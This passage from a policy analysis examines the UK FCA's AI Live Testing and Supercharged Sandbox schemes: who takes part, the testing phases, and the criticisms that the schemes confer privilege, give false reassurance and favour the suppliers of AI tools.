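The FCA's other AI scheme, AI Live Testing, lets firms use AI with real customers while the FCA and Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, advise them. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, a firm must have a well-developed system, have already done some testing and plan to launch within months. The system must matter to financial services, so a tool for the firm's own IT or human resources department may not qualify. The system should also further the FCA's objectives and potentially contribute to economic growth.

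Meeting these criteria does not guarantee a place. An FCA panel also considers how innovative the project is and what benefit it offers, and tries to include both large and small firms. The FCA has "absolute discretion" over whether a firm can continue to take part.

The work has three phases, illustrated here by a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant suggests how customers could use their savings. In the discovery phase, the bank, the FCA and Advai identify the main risks, such as the assistant encouraging someone with high-interest debts to invest. They then examine the bank's testing plan. A plan that measures only whether customers like the suggestions would miss this risk, so the bank would also need to check the suggestions against customers' debts. Finally, the bank runs the assistant with real customers and monitors it, and all three assess the findings. The FCA may give the bank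 individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it where appropriate.

Each group tests for about six months, although the length varies. That is long enough to find out whether the assistant confuses people or ignores their debts, but not whether an investment suggestion was good, which may take years.

The first group consisted of NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. The second group began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) lists its members as Barclays, Experian, UBS, GoCardless, Coadjute, Aereve, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group (again through Scottish Widows). Their projects include investment support, credit score insights and money laundering detection. Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026) confirms that the tests involve real customers.

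The FCA promised an evaluation by the end of 2026 but now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. On 19 October 2026 it issued examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the two AI schemes and partly from its ordinary supervision, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). One firm used AI to rewrite its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to raise a problem, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports. These examples do not show whether live testing made any product safer.

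The FCA, like the MHRA, may later have to act against a firm it has advised. This may also make some firms wary, and it is why organisations that responded to the consultation wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision.

### The charge of privilege

Knight and Mitchell (2020), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, argue that the advantages a sandbox gives firms can distort the market and encourage cronyism. Participants usually get some combination of lighter rules, limits on their liability, advice from the regulator and faster decisions. Competitors outside the sandbox go without these, even if their products are just as good.

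The findings on fundraising strengthen this argument. If admission raises a firm's chance of finding investors by half, the FCA is distributing something valuable, and in 2025–26 it turned away about nine applicants in ten. A rejected firm may lose investors to a rival that the FCA accepted. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, because the benefit is valuable partly because few firms can have it. But nothing suggests that established companies set the limit on places, and the fundraising study found that the gains went to small, young firms rather than large ones.

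The AI schemes raise a different concern about who benefits. Scottish Widows has been in both Live Testing groups and the second Supercharged group. There may be good reasons, since each place in Live Testing is for a particular use of AI. But the company belongs to one of Britain's largest banking groups, which can afford its own lawyers and engineers, and the FCA has not explained why Scottish Widows needed support three times.

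The FCA has insisted that it does not "pick winners", according to a Deloitte report quoted by Hellmann and colleagues. But firms told Deloitte that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. However the FCA describes its selection, it has to choose among 142 applications for 14 places, and investors will notice which firms it accepts.

A better defence is that firms outside the sandbox may benefit too. Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and the other start-ups there raised more money. They suggest that firms can copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, after the FCA agreed that investors on one crowdfunding platform could certify themselves through online quizzes, other platforms could expect it to accept the same method. But the industries with sandbox firms, only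 about 5% of all industries, contained about half of Britain's high-growth start-ups, so they may have been growing fast already.

Cornelli and colleagues recommend that regulators publish what they learn, so that other firms benefit as well as participants. The FCA does this to some extent by publishing examples of good practice. In November 2026 it also launched a public online database of AI uses from more than 200 organisations. A rejected firm can learn from both, but it does not get a case officer or a waiver.

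### The charge of false reassurance

Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, argue that sandboxes accept the industry's own account of innovation and make the risky products they admit look safe, which they call "riskwashing". This is nearly the opposite of Knight and Mitchell's concern about the firms that a sandbox leaves out. Brown and Piroska propose giving more bodies the power to block a product.

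The FCA states that a place in the Supercharged Sandbox does not indicate its "approval, endorsement, or authorisation", and that Live Testing is not meant to certify or audit a system. These disclaimers are clear, but they work only if people heed them. Investors seem to have treated admission to the original sandbox as a recommendation even before the tests finished.

Proving the charge would require evidence about customers, for example that they lost more money on sandbox products than on similar products outside the sandbox. Brown and Piroska's argument is mainly theoretical, and Cornelli and colleagues thought in 2020 that it was too early to measure the effect on consumers. The FCA reported in its first-year review that 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group were continuing towards a wider launch. This could mean that the FCA chose sound products, or that the tests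 rarely stopped bad ones.

The concern matters more for AI because the FCA has decided to rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones. In 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA’s AI testing initiative*. The Bank of England rejected that description of its own work. The FCA can cite its testing schemes as evidence of action, but 15 places in Live Testing cover very little of the AI that British financial firms use.

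Giving other bodies a veto, as Brown and Piroska propose, would make it harder for one enthusiastic regulator to approve a product without enough scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sandboxes move partly in this direction by involving data protection authorities. A veto would also cause delays, which are hardest on small firms. A simpler step would be for the FCA to publish how many products each group of tests stopped or changed, and why.

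### Gifts from suppliers

The Supercharged Sandbox depends on companies that sell AI. Nvidia and NayaOne have supported both groups, and in July 2026 the FCA announced that Anthropic would give the second group access to its Claude models and its coding tool. The FCA did not say whether it pays for any of this or the companies donate it.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to give their products away. A start-up that spends five months building its system with Claude and Nvidia's software would need time and money to switch, so it may well become a paying customer. This is ordinary marketing, but it takes place inside a regulator's programme, and rival suppliers do not get the same introduction to these start-ups.

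The equipment can also influence which projects get in. Applicants have to show that they need this particular environment, which favours systems that use a lot of computing power. This benefits Nvidia without the company having to ask for it. A firm with a simple fraud model that runs on a laptop might do just as much good but would find it harder to show such a need.

Influence over the FCA's policy would be more serious. Financial firms told the FCA that the makers of AI models often cannot or will not explain how the models work, and asked how much openness the rules require. A strict answer would put pressure on Anthropic and its competitors. In April 2026 British regulators were also assessing the risk that Anthropic's Mythos model posed to banks. An agency that relies on a company to run a popular programme may hesitate to make demands of it. There is no evidence that the FCA has held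 back in this way, and none of the published admission criteria gives suppliers a say in admissions.

Advai's commercial interests are another reason to watch its role in Live Testing. The FCA gives Advai everything that firms submit, including their applications, so the company learns about the weaknesses of potential customers. Its staff have signed confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops and systems, which should protect the information. But Advai sells automated testing and also advises the FCA on how firms should test AI, so it would probably gain business if the FCA came to expect more automated testing from every firm.

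The FCA could reduce these risks by publishing its agreements with suppliers, including what each contribution is worth, and by letting participants choose between competing models and computing services. It could also ask a technical adviser that doesn't sell testing products to review the Live Testing evaluation before publication.
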